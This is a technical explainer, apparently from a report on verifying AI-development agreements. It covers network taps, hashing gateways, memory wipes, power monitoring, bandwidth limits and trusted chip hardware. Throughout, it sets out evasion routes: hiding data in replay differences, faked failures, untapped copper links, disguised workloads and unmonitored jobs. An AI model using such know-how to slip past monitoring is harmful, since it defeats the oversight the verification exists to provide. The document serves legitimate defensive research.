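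Network engineers call traffic between a data center and the outside world *north-south* traffic, and traffic between the machines inside it *east-west* traffic. The gateway handles only north-south traffic, so the Verifier also needs guards, cameras and inspections to make sure the cluster has no other connection.

Data travel through a network in packets, each with a payload, such as part of a model's answer, and headers, which contain delivery information. Connections from outside are normally encrypted, so the gateway sits just behind the machine that decrypts them. If the Prover also encrypts traffic inside the data center, the gateway hashes the encrypted data, and the Prover must keep the keys so that the evaluation computers can decrypt the records later.

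The gateway first removes places where the Prover could hide a message, such as header fields that can hold almost any value and variations in the time between packets. A component called the *active warden* overwrites these fields and releases the packets on a fixed schedule. Some of the new values must be unpredictable, or outsiders could take over a connection. But if either the Prover or the Verifier chose the values, it could use them to send messages. Each side therefore installs a random-number generator. Both generators commit to a number before either reveals it, and the gateway combines the two. The result is unpredictable as long as at least one generator works properly. The generators prepare these numbers in advance, so packets don't have to wait for them.

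A hash processor then hashes the payloads, several packets at a time, and sends the hashes to the Verifier over a separate optical fiber. The Verifier relies on this processor, but it also has access to the Prover's data, so the Prover has to make sure that it sends out only correct hashes. A passive splitter, the same simple glass part used with the paired evaluation devices, gives the Prover a copy of everything on the fiber. The Prover compares these hashes with ones it recomputes from its own records. As with the evaluation devices, the hashes leave through a timing device that the Prover controls, and the hash processor checks a copy of the timing device's output.

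| Part | Who has to trust it | How the parties check it |
|---|---|---|
| Optical splitters | Both sides | Either side can inspect the glass |
| Random-number generators | Each side trusts its own | Each generator has to commit before the other reveals its number |
| Active warden | Neither side | Both compare its output with the agreed numbers |
| Hash processor | The Verifier | The Prover recomputes every hash |
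| Timing device for the hashes | The Prover | The hash processor compares the hashes before and after |

Baker and colleagues would instead have both sides vet the same open design for the taps, which would again mean trusting a shared processor.

The Prover has to store all the plaintext behind the hashes for as long as the Verifier may ask for it. For a cluster of 100,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, Cankaya and colleagues calculate that this could require 1,260 petabytes a year. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data center. This deliberately pessimistic estimate assumes that every token travels in its own packet with about 200 bytes of packaging and that the data is not compressed. With one hash per packet, the Verifier would have to store another 200 petabytes, but hashing 100 packets together would reduce this to 2 petabytes.

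Larger groups also make the text behind a hash harder to guess. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that one specialized chip could identify a meaningful sequence of fewer than seven tokens from its hash within a month. They recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message or hashing many packets together.

### One request from cable to verdict

Suppose the gateway hashes packets in groups of 150, with one token in each packet. Two customers send requests to a model, and the answers are 120 and 70 tokens long. If the packets leave in order, the first hash covers the whole first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. The remaining 40 tokens go into the next group.

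Each side records when the first hash arrives. The hash processor does not supply its own timestamp, since the last digits could contain a hidden message. The Prover checks the hash, stores the requests and answers, and adds an entry to its *manifest*, a list of which data belong to which hashes. It also records the details needed to repeat the calculation, such as the model, software version, random seed and the other requests the chips processed at the same time.

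Months later, the Verifier selects this hash at random. The Prover must deliver the plaintext and the manifest entry to the isolated evaluation computers in its data center. These computers rebuild the 150 packets and check that they produce the same hash. They then run the declared model on the two requests and compare the new answers with the recorded ones. Finally, they check whether the rules allowed this model and this use, and the Verifier learns only the verdict.

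Cankaya describes two ways the check can fail, apart from a disagreement between the evaluation computers. If the plaintext is missing or has a different hash, the Prover has failed outright. If the model gives a different answer, the Prover may have made a false declaration or there may be a technical fault.

Faults make enforcement difficult. An agreement would soon collapse if the Verifier treated every fault as a violation, but the Prover would have little reason to comply if it could always use faults as an excuse. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to measure how often systems fail when the Prover is complying, and to agree beforehand on how much the Prover must disclose when something goes wrong.

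A fairly small number of checks could detect the theft of a whole model. The finished model from the laboratory's run takes up 1 terabyte at two bytes per weight. Sending it disguised as customers' answers would take about 33 million groups of 150 packets. A cluster of 100,000 chips sends about 115 billion groups a day. If the Verifier checked 10,400 randomly chosen groups a day, it would have a 95% chance of selecting at least one false group before the whole model had been sent. Sending the model more slowly would not help the Prover, because the Verifier would have more days to check.

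### What can still get past the gateway

This calculation assumes that a false answer always fails when checked. But replays often differ slightly from the original, so the Verifier may have to accept answers that do not match exactly. A Prover could hide information in those differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could leak this way. A cluster of 200,000 chips at full capacity could then leak about 40 megabits per second, enough to send out the laboratory's model in under three days.

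This is the largest remaining leak in the design, and exactly reproducible text generation could nearly eliminate it. The deterministic software that makes training transcripts easier to check is therefore just as important here. The active warden could also add a little noise when the model chooses each token, enough to hide the differences between chips without making the answers noticeably worse.

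Other leaks are much smaller. For example, a Prover could send information by faking hardware failures, but at the normal failure rate this would carry only about a kilobit per day. The Verifier could also check the records for suspicious patterns of failures.

Even a very slow leak matters if the result of the secret work is short, such as a description of a new training method. The design also does not restrict messages hidden in the requests that customers and developers send into the cluster. Cankaya and colleagues therefore want other measures that show what the chips are doing between the requests the Prover has declared.

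### Why training clusters are harder to tap

A fairly small group of chips can run a finished model on its own, so Cankaya suggests drawing the monitored boundary around pods of a few hundred chips. The chips exchange large amounts of data inside each pod, but the traffic crossing the boundary is mostly text, with occasional larger files. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that taps at the edge of a data center would cost less than 0.01% as much as the data center.

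A training run connects far more chips. Each of the laboratory's 8,000 chips exchanges 16 gigabytes during every 9.4-second step, for a total of about 14 terabytes per second, not counting the traffic within each copy of the model. The same chips would send about 3 gigabytes of answers per second if they were serving customers, less than 1/4,000 as much.

If the Verifier drew the boundary around the entire training cluster, the training data would go in through the gateway and the finished model would come out. The evaluation computers can replay a customer's request in seconds, but the finished model takes months of computation to produce, so the Verifier would again need a training transcript and replays of its segments to account for the model.

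It could also tap the links inside the cluster. Cankaya estimates that this would cost 0.2–1.5% as much as the data center, and expects the taps to record only random samples of the traffic. An active warden would delay the packets and slow training, so the taps would have to be passive splitters. These divert some of the light, and engineers still have to find out whether enough is left for the fastest links to work reliably.

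Chips within a rack often communicate over copper cables instead of optical links, and a passive splitter cannot tap copper. To monitor these cables, the Verifier would need help from the companies that make the switches or the devices that refresh the signal. Cankaya expects at least a year of preparation before manufacturing could begin.

The recorded data would also be hard to interpret, because they would be intermediate numbers from the calculation, which mean little without the Prover's account of the run. Baker and colleagues add that taps are useful only if the traffic is unencrypted or the Prover shares the keys. With Nvidia's newer chips, the Prover might therefore have to turn off the encryption that protects customers.

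### Memory challenges

The gateway does not show what happens inside the cluster between declared jobs, when chips could be training a forbidden model and keeping it in memory. A *memory challenge* tests what a machine is storing by requesting data from a random location and timing the response.

A machine can fetch data from its own working memory faster than from anywhere else, so a quick answer is evidence that the data were already on the machine. According to Cankaya, reading local memory takes about 100 nanoseconds, while fetching data from another server takes one to two microseconds. Nobody has yet shown that a device on a data center's network can reliably detect this difference.

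The same method can show that a machine is storing little else. The Verifier has the Prover fill the entire memory with random-looking data, then asks for samples of it. If the machine returns every sample correctly and on time, it cannot have kept much room for a secret model. Filling the memory also wipes what was there before, so any new data must have come in through the gateway or from the chips' own work. A secret training run would have to start again after every wipe, unless the Prover had kept a copy elsewhere.

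Researchers originally developed methods for proving memory erasure to remove malicious software from cheap devices without special security hardware. Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025) compared these methods experimentally for the first time in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*. They found the methods feasible, and the best one depended on the device, the network and the level of security required. Slow devices could take several seconds to erase their memory and prove it, and a data center has far more memory to fill.

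### Wiping a server

In *Memory Wipes*, the engineering firm Amodo Design tested the idea on AI hardware and compared two ways to fill the memory. The Verifier could send all the random data over the network, but at 400 gigabits per second this would take two to three hours for a rack with 500 terabytes of memory and storage. Amodo instead had the machine generate the data itself from a short random number.

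Each value is a hash of its location and several earlier values, so a machine that has thrown a value away has to recompute a long chain of others before it can answer. Amodo allowed one millisecond per answer. In that time, the host processor it tested could compute about 40,900 hashes, while recomputing a missing value would take at least 65,536, only 1.6 times as many. The test therefore proves little if the Prover has access to much faster hardware.

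Generating the data takes a lot of computation because most of the values are intermediate steps. Amodo first calculated that filling 130 gibibytes of memory would take 61 hours, because the machine would need to compute 2,084 times as many values as it finally stored. Dividing the memory into smaller chunks and filling them in parallel made this much faster.

Amodo first demonstrated the method on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small hobbyist computer, wiping more than 1,900 megabytes of its 2 gigabytes of working memory and all of an attached solid-state drive. Amodo then measured hashing speeds on a server with Nvidia H200 chips and scaled up the results to one tray of a GB200, a rack system in Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Amodo estimated that wiping the tray's working memory would take 43 minutes. This figure corrects its first calculation, which left out one of the security requirements.

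Disks were much slower. Amodo filled a one-terabyte drive with an advertised speed of 4,000 megabytes per second. The drive slowed sharply after about 12 gibibytes and averaged only about 160 mebibytes per second over the whole test, so filling it took an hour and 35 minutes. At that rate, filling the 15 terabytes of storage in a GB200 system would take about 24 hours. Writing to several drives at once might shorten this, but Amodo has not tested it yet.

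A 43-minute wipe every day would take up about 3% of the cluster's time, while a 24-hour wipe every week would take up 14%. But the shorter wipe leaves the disks untouched. 15 terabytes of disk space is enough for two full checkpoints of the laboratory's run, so a Prover could save its forbidden model there and continue training afterward. Amodo is considering data centers that keep storage separate from the computing trays, where the Verifier might be able to monitor the storage in another way.

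Some working memory must also stay unwiped, because the machine needs an operating system, drivers and security keys to carry out the procedure. Amodo hopes to reduce this to less than one gibibyte. That is a tiny share of a tray's memory, but 2,000 trays keeping one gibibyte each could store about two terabytes, twice the size of the laboratory's finished model. Network switches have memory too, and Amodo has not worked out how to wipe it.

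The Prover also has to wipe all connected machines at the same time, or disconnect them. Otherwise it could move data to a machine that the Verifier is not testing. A one-millisecond limit does not prevent this, because a server can fetch data from its neighbor hundreds of times faster than that.

### Power meters and other sensors

The third layer uses physical measurements, such as power use, temperature and electromagnetic signals, to estimate how much computing took place. The Verifier compares the estimate with the jobs the Prover declared. Baker and colleagues describe three possible signs of hidden work: a declared job takes longer than it should, the chips use more power than the job needs, or the pattern of measurements does not fit the type of job.

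Sensors can be simple and need not interfere with the chips. They provide no information about which data or model the chips used, so the Verifier would combine them with replays. It would use the replays to check whether the declared jobs were real, and the sensors to check whether those jobs account for all the computing.

To interpret the measurements, the Verifier has to know how quickly an efficient developer could have done the declared work and how much power that would have used. Nobody has a complete method for calculating this. A Prover might also run its declared jobs inefficiently on purpose and use the time it gained for something else.

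The company Lucid Computing is building a testbed for such methods with racks of H100 servers. One of its targets, given in *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, is to estimate computation from power use to within 10%. That would help find large violations but would not be accurate enough for the laboratory in the example. A tenth of its 20,000 H100s, running at 40% of their top speed, could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, above the limit of 10²⁵ FLOP.

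Precise measurements might require a sensor for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less accurate. Baker and colleagues therefore consider outside monitoring most suitable while a small amount of undeclared computing is still tolerable. The tolerable amount will shrink as algorithms improve.

### Closing the other ways out

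The gateway is useful only if data cannot leave by another route. Computers give off radio waves, heat and sound, and they share power lines and cooling pipes with the rest of the building. Any of these could act as a *side channel*, an unintended path for information. A Prover that owns the building could also hide transmitters in its equipment.

Blocking every signal would be very expensive. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Cankaya works, aims only to limit secret communication to a few kilobits per second. That would be too slow to copy a large model in a useful amount of time, and far too slow for chips in different places to train one together in the usual way.

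The proposed defenses work together, so a covert adversary would have to get past all of them without leaving evidence. Metal enclosures around groups of racks, filters on the power lines and breaks in other solid connections would weaken any signal. Jammers would add noise, and sensors would check for unauthorized transmissions. Guards would control access to the building, and inspectors would arrive unannounced and take some of the equipment apart.

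MIRI estimates that the parts would cost between $35,000 and $150,000 for a group of eight racks. Each rack costs about $4 million, so this is roughly 0.1% to 0.5% of their price. The estimate excludes guards and inspections, which could cost far more. Taking ten racks apart for a thorough inspection could destroy tens of millions of dollars' worth of equipment each time. The price of the power filters is also uncertain, because manufacturers currently make most of them to order.

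These figures come from three weeks of research, and MIRI expects governments to want a tested prototype before they rely on such a design. If the defenses worked as intended, the remaining leak through the walls would be thousands of times smaller than the 40 megabits per second that could escape in a model's answers. Better enclosures would then barely reduce the total leak until developers made those answers exactly reproducible.

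### What engineers have built

Most of the individual parts have some precedent, but nobody has shown that a complete system works against a determined opponent.

| Part | What exists | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Network taps | Commercial devices, including 60 at the German stock exchange | Taps that rival states can use without trusting each other's chips |
| Active warden | A research prototype for links of 100 gigabits per second | A version in simple, dedicated circuits |
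| Secure gateway | A design and a small software simulation | A working device |
| Memory wipes | A demonstration on a Raspberry Pi and speed tests on an H200 server | A proven wipe of a complete AI rack |
| Side-channel defenses | Commercial enclosures and filters | A tested combination for AI clusters |

The software simulation of the gateway handled about 39 megabits per second. The 100,000-chip cluster in the storage estimate would send about 320 gigabits per second, more than 8,000 times as much. Dedicated hardware can hash data at such speeds, and the load can be split among several devices, so speed is probably not the main obstacle. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers would need a few months to build a demonstration device. Security specialists would then have to try to defeat it.

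Amodo Design is working on a pilot that combines network taps with replays on a rack of H200 chips. The pilot uses DiFR, a method for checking a model's answers when replays don't match exactly. It is an early test of whether the parts work together, on a far smaller scale than a training cluster. After leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support tools for pacing AI development, Amodo Design wrote *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, which also lists projects on packet hashing, power analysis, tap design and memory wipes.

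Another weakness in this research is that designers usually test their own ideas. Lucid's testbed addresses this by having a government-funded institute plan the attacks without showing Lucid Computing the plan in advance. The institute will publish the results even if the defenses fail. Besides the power target, the monitors have to detect chips moved without permission and network traffic above an approved limit.

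Estimates of when such technology could be ready vary. The AI Futures Project's recommended scenario relies on it to monitor licensed data centers that the United States and China would open to each other's auditors. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post about the scenario, puts the technology described in the project's verification supplement one to two years away. The blog's author had recently recommended grants for organizations developing it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a University of Oxford report, is slightly more cautious, concluding that states could verify compliance with rules on AI development in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort that included building and installing special-purpose monitoring hardware.

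## Telling a training run from other computing

The Verifier has to decide which readings from a power meter or network tap indicate a training run. That depends on how the agreement defines a training run and on whether training differs from other computing in a way a monitor can measure.

### What counts as one run

Shavit defines a large run as one that uses more than H FLOP, where H is the limit the parties choose. This is enough to calculate how many chips to inspect, but it doesn't specify where a run begins and ends. A workable definition of a training run is all the computing that went into a set of weights, from their random starting values to the version under inspection, even if it was split across different jobs, places or times.

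Suppose the laboratory in the earlier example reports its run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP as four runs of 7.5 × 10²⁴, each below the limit of 10²⁵. Each run after the first starts from the weights the previous one produced, so all four train one model and their compute should be added together. The Verifier can establish this if every transcript must start from either random weights or the final weights of another transcript, as in Proof-of-Learning.

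The same definition is too strict for fine-tuning. If a company downloads a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train and fine-tunes it with another 10²⁰, the total is far above the limit, although the company did only a millionth of the computation. Some proposals therefore count fine-tuning separately. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) describes a treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues in 2025 that would ban training new models above 10²⁴ FLOP and fine-tuning above 10²³. For a model with 500 billion weights, 10²³ FLOP is enough to train on about 33 billion tokens. The fine-tuning limit has to apply to the total across repeated rounds, because otherwise ten permitted rounds could add up to 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit for a new model.

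The limit can also depend on the training data. The US executive order in effect from October 2023 to January 2025 required reports on runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, but the threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Measuring only the size of a run is not enough to determine which threshold applies.

With reinforcement learning, the parties have to decide which operations to count. Suppose the laboratory's model writes 1 trillion tokens of attempted answers, and the laboratory trains it on the best tenth. Writing the answers takes about two operations per weight and token, or 10²⁴ FLOP. Training on the selected answers takes about six, or 3 × 10²³ FLOP. If the limit for this stage is 10²⁴ FLOP, the work is legal only if the rule leaves out the writing. Counting both gives a better measure of the compute that went into the model, but the Verifier then has to link inference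 to a particular training run, which is difficult because the chips do the same work when they serve customers.

A climate simulation trains no model, so it is clearly outside the definition, but it is hard to recognize. Shavit knew of no straightforward way to tell whether a chip is training a model or running some other large calculation, and would exempt some chips from logging until someone finds one. The guarantee would then cover only the chips the Prover had agreed to have monitored, and the Verifier would have to push to have a larger share monitored over time.

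A run spread over several sites is still one run, because all the sites are working on the same model. Weight snapshots fit this definition well, but rules that apply only to large clusters do not. The treaty proposal would require registration of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, but a model could in principle be trained across many smaller clusters.

### Whether dangerous models need large runs

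Shavit's plan depends on two premises about AI development, and he treated both as uncertain in 2023. One is that the most capable, and so most dangerous, models need large training runs. As evidence, he cited the many recent breakthroughs that had come from using more compute, abilities that seemed to appear only in the largest models, and leading companies' continued investment in bigger clusters. But he noted that developers can often achieve a single narrow ability with a much smaller run.

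Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the compute needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years at the low estimate, or in less than 14 months at the high one. The parties could keep lowering the threshold, but each tenfold cut requires about ten times as many chip inspections and brings more ordinary research under the rules. Barnett expects this approach to become infeasible if one consumer chip is ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

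Developers can also get more out of a finished model by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) illustrates this with an ability that would normally take 10²⁶ FLOP of training but might take only 10²⁴ if the model did more work on each question. The threshold in the EU's AI Act counts training compute but not inference, as did the one in the US executive order. Barnett adds that if dangerous uses need a lot of inference, they may be possible only on large clusters already being monitored. But running one copy of a frontier model takes only a few chips, while training it may take 10,000 to 100,000.

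The premise is therefore more reliable for the first model to reach a new level of ability than for later models that match it. A limit on large runs can delay the first model, but its effect on later ones weakens every year. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on verification, also doubts that checking a model's total training FLOP, or the split between training and inference, would be enough to catch covert development.

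### Whether large runs need closely linked chips

The other premise is that large runs need many specialized chips with fast links between them. An H100 can exchange 900 gigabytes per second with nearby chips, while Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card can exchange 64. Shavit already knew of research suggesting that developers might train large models over slow links, though this would take substantially more money and time.

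In low-communication training, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, and then the sites compress their changes and combine them. *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports training a model with 72 billion weights this way over ordinary internet connections, with participants free to join and leave. The model was broadly competitive with models of similar size trained in data centers. According to Rahman, the project compressed its changes 146-fold with negligible loss of quality, and the chips spent 94.5% of their time computing, so the slow connections caused little delay.

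Covenant-72B is only about a seventh the size of the laboratory's model, and the evidence for larger runs comes from simulation. Rahman's simulator predicts that distributed runs could exceed the thresholds in current laws, although efficiency falls sharply as the number of sites grows. Rahman recommends that governments register clusters by their total memory as well as their computing power, and use whistleblowers, chip tracking and financial investigations to find clusters that registration misses.

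These results weaken the assumption that the chips must be in one place, but not that there must be many of them. Distributed training usually needs more chips for the same result, because some work is lost when the model copies diverge. Distributed training is therefore a bigger problem for a Verifier that looks for large buildings than for one that tracks and inspects individual chips. If consumer chips became good enough, Shavit's fallback would be to search for data centers, regulate the high-capacity switches that connect such chips, or attach a monitoring processor to the chips.

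### Power and telemetry

Some researchers have tried to recognize training directly from its physical effects. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measured an AI chip's electric current with an external sensor for 23.4 hours in all. It reports that a model fitted only to permitted work, meaning inference and idling, flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, including training that the researchers had disguised in five ways. But the method depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. If the Prover trains a model during that recording, the monitor can miss later training.

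Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested a classifier that uses readings the chips report about themselves. They tested it on nine types of chip over five rounds in which one side improved the monitor and the other improved the disguises. The classifier was right 98.2% of the time overall, but only 43% to 87% of the time on the hardest disguised workloads. The readings also come from the Prover's own chips, so the Verifier would need another reason to trust them.

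Even a perfect classifier of this kind would show only that a chip was training a model. The Verifier would still have to find out whether thousands of such chips were training one large model or thousands of small ones.

### Bandwidth as a test

Copies of a model that train together must exchange updates about as large as the model, while copies that serve customers mostly exchange text with the outside world. A Verifier could therefore limit how much data enters and leaves each rack, which would make large-scale training very slow but let inference continue. Network equipment outside the chips would enforce the limit, so the chips would not need a built-in cap.

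Suppose a model has a trillion weights, each rack holds a full copy, and an update takes one byte per weight. At a limit of 10 megabytes per second, sending one update takes

10¹² bytes ÷ 10⁷ bytes per second = 100,000 seconds

or about 28 hours. If a training step normally takes ten seconds and every step needs an exchange, training becomes about 10,000 times slower. Now suppose the same rack has 72 chips that each produce 10,000 tokens per second, at two bytes per token. Its text output is 1.44 megabytes per second, about a seventh of the limit.

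Compression greatly reduces the first figure. If the update starts at four bytes per weight and shrinks 146-fold, as in Covenant-72B, it comes to about 27 gigabytes.

| Limit per rack | Update at one byte per weight | Update after 146-fold compression |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megabyte per second | 11.6 days | 7.6 hours |
| 10 megabytes per second | 28 hours | 46 minutes |
| 125 megabytes per second | 2.2 hours | 3.7 minutes |

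If the racks also exchanged updates only once every 30 steps, then at the middle limit they would compute for five minutes and send data for 46 minutes. Training would be about ten times slower, instead of 10,000 times. Nobody has shown that a trillion-weight model would train well this way across thousands of racks, but the protection a limit offers clearly depends on the best compression available.

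*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) tested the idea on two servers with two A100 chips each. Ordinary training of small language models sent 2 to 3 gigabytes per second between the servers, while answering text questions sent about 10 kilobytes per second. Generating images came closest to the proposed limit of 1 megabyte per second, peaking at about 700 kilobytes per second. Low-communication training cut total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but its bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes per second were still easy to distinguish from inference.

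The experiment shows a large gap between the two kinds of work, but it used only four chips. The monitoring software also ran on the Prover's machines, so a dishonest Prover could have falsified the readings. With a strict limit of 1 megabyte per second, loading the laboratory's finished model would take more than 11 days, so approved weights would need a separate route into the rack. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest passing them through a server that the Verifier trusts.

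Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes a much looser limit of 125 megabytes per second per rack, because customers may send many images. To compensate, it limits each rack's memory to what running current models requires. Training a model ten times larger than today's would take roughly 60 times as much memory as one rack has. A router would send requests to racks at random, which would make it hard for the racks to divide a model among themselves. Lucid Computing estimates that training a model that large would take at least 350 times as many chips or 350 times as long. An AI system produced that estimate, and nobody has built or attacked the design. The design offers weaker protection against training models no larger than current ones.

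Reinforcement learning is the most serious challenge to bandwidth limits. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that the limits might barely slow it, because much of the work is generating and scoring attempts, which is inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test reinforcement learning or low-rank fine-tuning, which produces small updates because it changes few weights. A bandwidth limit is therefore better evidence that no one is training a large new model from scratch than that no one is improving an existing one.

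### Reading the program

The Verifier could instead examine the code the chips ran. Ordinary training code is easy to recognize because it calculates corrections and applies them to the weights. But a Prover could write the code in an unfamiliar way or use a training method the Verifier has never seen.

*Rice's theorem*, a result from the theory of computation, states that no automatic procedure can correctly decide for every possible program whether its behavior has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. If "produces a better-trained model" is a property of behavior that only some programs have, no automatic check can detect it correctly in all programs.

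The Verifier can still classify some programs. The theorem covers programs in general, including ones that might run forever, but an agreement could allow only a much simpler kind. For example, it could require developers to build their programs from a fixed list of operations, without open-ended loops. The Verifier could also reject any program it could not classify, though it would sometimes reject harmless ones. The simplest option is for the parties to approve particular inference programs and model weights in advance, so that the Verifier only has to compare hashes.

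None of these solutions defines what counts as training in an unfamiliar program. Restrictions on code would also burden developers, who change their software often. And someone the Verifier trusts has to read the code, which may contain some of the Prover's most valuable secrets.

### Compartmentalization

*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes a test that does not require reading the program. The Prover commits to fixed model weights and inference code, then must divide its data center's recorded traffic into pairs of inputs and outputs. The work is *compartmentalized* if every input and output is below an agreed size and the Prover can reproduce each output from its input and the committed weights and code, using no more than an agreed amount of computing.

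Serving customers fits this definition because each answer depends on one conversation and a model that does not change. Suppose the parties limit input to 2 megabytes, enough for a million tokens at two bytes each. The laboratory's model would need about 10¹⁸ FLOP to read them, not counting the extra work of relating distant tokens to each other, so suppose the parties set that as the computing limit.

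The laboratory's training run far exceeds both limits. To reproduce the finished model, the Prover would need all 10 trillion training tokens. These make up 20 terabytes of input, 10 million times the input limit. The computation would take 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 30 million times the computation limit.

Dividing the run into separate steps still leaves each step far over the limits. A single step uses 20 megabytes of text, 10 times the input limit, and 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, 30 times the compute limit. It also starts from the weights and running averages from the previous step. These count as input because they are not among the committed files, and at 6 terabytes they are 3 million times the limit. Even if 146-fold compression worked on all of them, they would still be about 20,000 times the limit.

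The Verifier checks the size of particular inputs and outputs and how much compute particular finite calculations take. It does not have to determine what a program does, so Rice's theorem is not an obstacle, and the Prover can keep its code and data confidential. The paper argues that no data center could pass the test during a frontier training run, even with a training method designed to pass it. This argument is theoretical, and its strength depends on how small the inputs to useful training can become.

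Some kinds of training come much closer to the limits. If the laboratory fine-tuned its model by training 50 million added weights, those weights and their running averages would take up 600 megabytes, which is 300 times the limit instead of 3 million times. In reinforcement learning, generating the attempts would pass the test because it is inference. The test would then have to detect the weight updates, which it could not do if they ran on undeclared chips.

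Harmless work can also fail the check. A long video may exceed the limit on input, and a climate simulation that runs for weeks carries a large, changing state from one stage to the next, much as training does. The parties would need larger limits or a separate check for such work, and each exception would make training easier to hide.

The definition also requires exact reproduction, which many inference systems do not yet offer. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes a related test that tolerates small differences. The Prover must show that a permitted calculation predicts a randomly chosen output well. A better prediction leaves less room in the output for the results of undeclared work.

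Finally, developers will want to replace old models with new ones, so the committed weights will have to change. If the Verifier accepts any new weights, the Prover could bring in a model it trained secretly elsewhere. To find out how the developer made the new model, the Verifier needs a training transcript again.

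## How little trusted hardware would be enough

Some ways of checking a Prover's claims need a trusted mechanism inside every AI chip, while others need only a sensor on a power cable. The minimum trusted hardware depends on the rule, the adversary, the time available and how often the Verifier can tolerate missing a violation.

### What "minimal" means

How often the Verifier can afford a miss depends partly on the adversary. Cankaya borrows a principle from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, under which a covert adversary has no reason to cheat if

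p × L > G

Here p is the probability of detection, L is what the adversary loses if the Verifier catches it, and G is what it expects to gain. If a company would lose ten times as much as it could gain, any p above 10% is enough to deter it. If a state expects a decisive military lead and would lose only 1.25 times as much as it could gain, p has to be above 80%. Hardware that deters the company could easily fail to deter the state.

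"Minimal" can also mean that a device has few functions, that it runs little code, or that few parties have to trust it. Less code is easier to check. Baker and colleagues note that the Linux operating system has millions of lines of code and that people found more than 1,000 security flaws in it in a few recent years. Some hypervisors, which are programs that separate the systems running on one computer, have only tens of thousands of lines.

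A design with less code can require more parties to trust each processor. The flexHEG design uses one fairly simple guarantee processor per AI chip, but both sides of an international agreement have to trust it. Cankaya's paired evaluation devices are at least three complete computers with far more code, but nobody has to trust a rival's processor.

### Why software reports are not enough

Suppose the Prover's software keeps a log, dates each entry and signs it with a key stored on a disk. The Prover can copy the program and the key to another machine and set its clock to any date, so an entry does not show which chip did the work or when. The Prover can also delete entries, and the Verifier could not tell the shortened log from an honest one. Hashing each entry together with the previous one lets an outsider detect that an entry was changed or deleted, but only if they already hold a copy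 of a hash computed after that entry was written.

Very little hardware is needed to fix part of this. In *TrInc*, Levin, Douceur and colleagues (2009) proposed a trusted component, essentially a key and a counter that never goes down, to stop participants in large computer networks from making conflicting statements to different people. The component signs each message together with a counter value and never uses the same value twice. A Prover with such a device could not show two inspectors different versions of entry 12, or drop the entry without leaving a gap in the numbers.

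The device does not need a trusted clock. A server that the Verifier trusts can send it a fresh random number to sign along with the entry, and record when it sent the number and when the reply arrived. The device must have signed the entry between those two times. A server that keeps such records acts as a *witness*.

However, a key and a counter do not force the Prover to record anything. If the Prover trains a model without ever asking for a signature, the counter does not advance and the log looks complete. Something outside the Prover's control has to trigger the recording, either continuously or at random times. Rattanavipanon and Tsudik describe the same problem in small unattended devices, where checks on demand miss malware that arrives and leaves between two checks.

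TEEs leave a similar gap. Gloria Z (2026) points out in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that an auditor can verify one protected job while the same machine runs another that skips all the monitoring. If a data center with 10,000 AI chips left 1% of its computing power unreported, that 1% could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in under four months at full speed.

### Removing the functions one at a time

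Shavit's plan relies on nine functions in each AI chip. Several protect against the same failure, so a Verifier could do without some if it had witnesses or more inspectors.

If a chip had no fixed identity, inspectors could not match it to the register, and the Prover could present the same compliant chip several times. Inspectors could attach their own seals or tags instead, but they would have to visit every chip they want to check. A chip that reports remotely needs a built-in identity and a secret key to sign its reports. If inspectors read all the logs in person, the chip doesn't need a key to sign them.

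Signed firmware is much harder to do without. If the chip doesn't require it, the owner could install firmware that records nothing. Inspecting the firmware does not show what ran earlier, and a witness receives only what the firmware sends. The only substitute is a device outside the chip that observes the work independently. Baker and colleagues also treat secure boot as the one prerequisite for on-chip monitoring. They require it to be at least tamper-evident and prefer a version with a secure private key. They consider TEEs and tamper-proofing useful but optional.

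Protection against old firmware overlaps with attestation. Signed firmware does not guarantee logging if the owner can reinstall a version from before the rules. Shavit adds that an owner might delay the update until shortly before an inspection. A chip that regularly attests its firmware version to a witness would expose both tricks. A new type of chip might need neither function for this purpose if its maker had only ever signed firmware that logs, although an early version could still have a flaw that a later one fixed.

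Interrupts prevent the Prover from controlling when snapshots are taken. Shavit considered having a trusted server request the snapshots, but the request would have to pass through the Prover's equipment, which would warn the Prover. If the firmware could not read the chip's memory, the log might show that a chip was busy but not which model it held. Network taps could supply some of the missing evidence, but the Verifier would need the Prover's records to interpret it.

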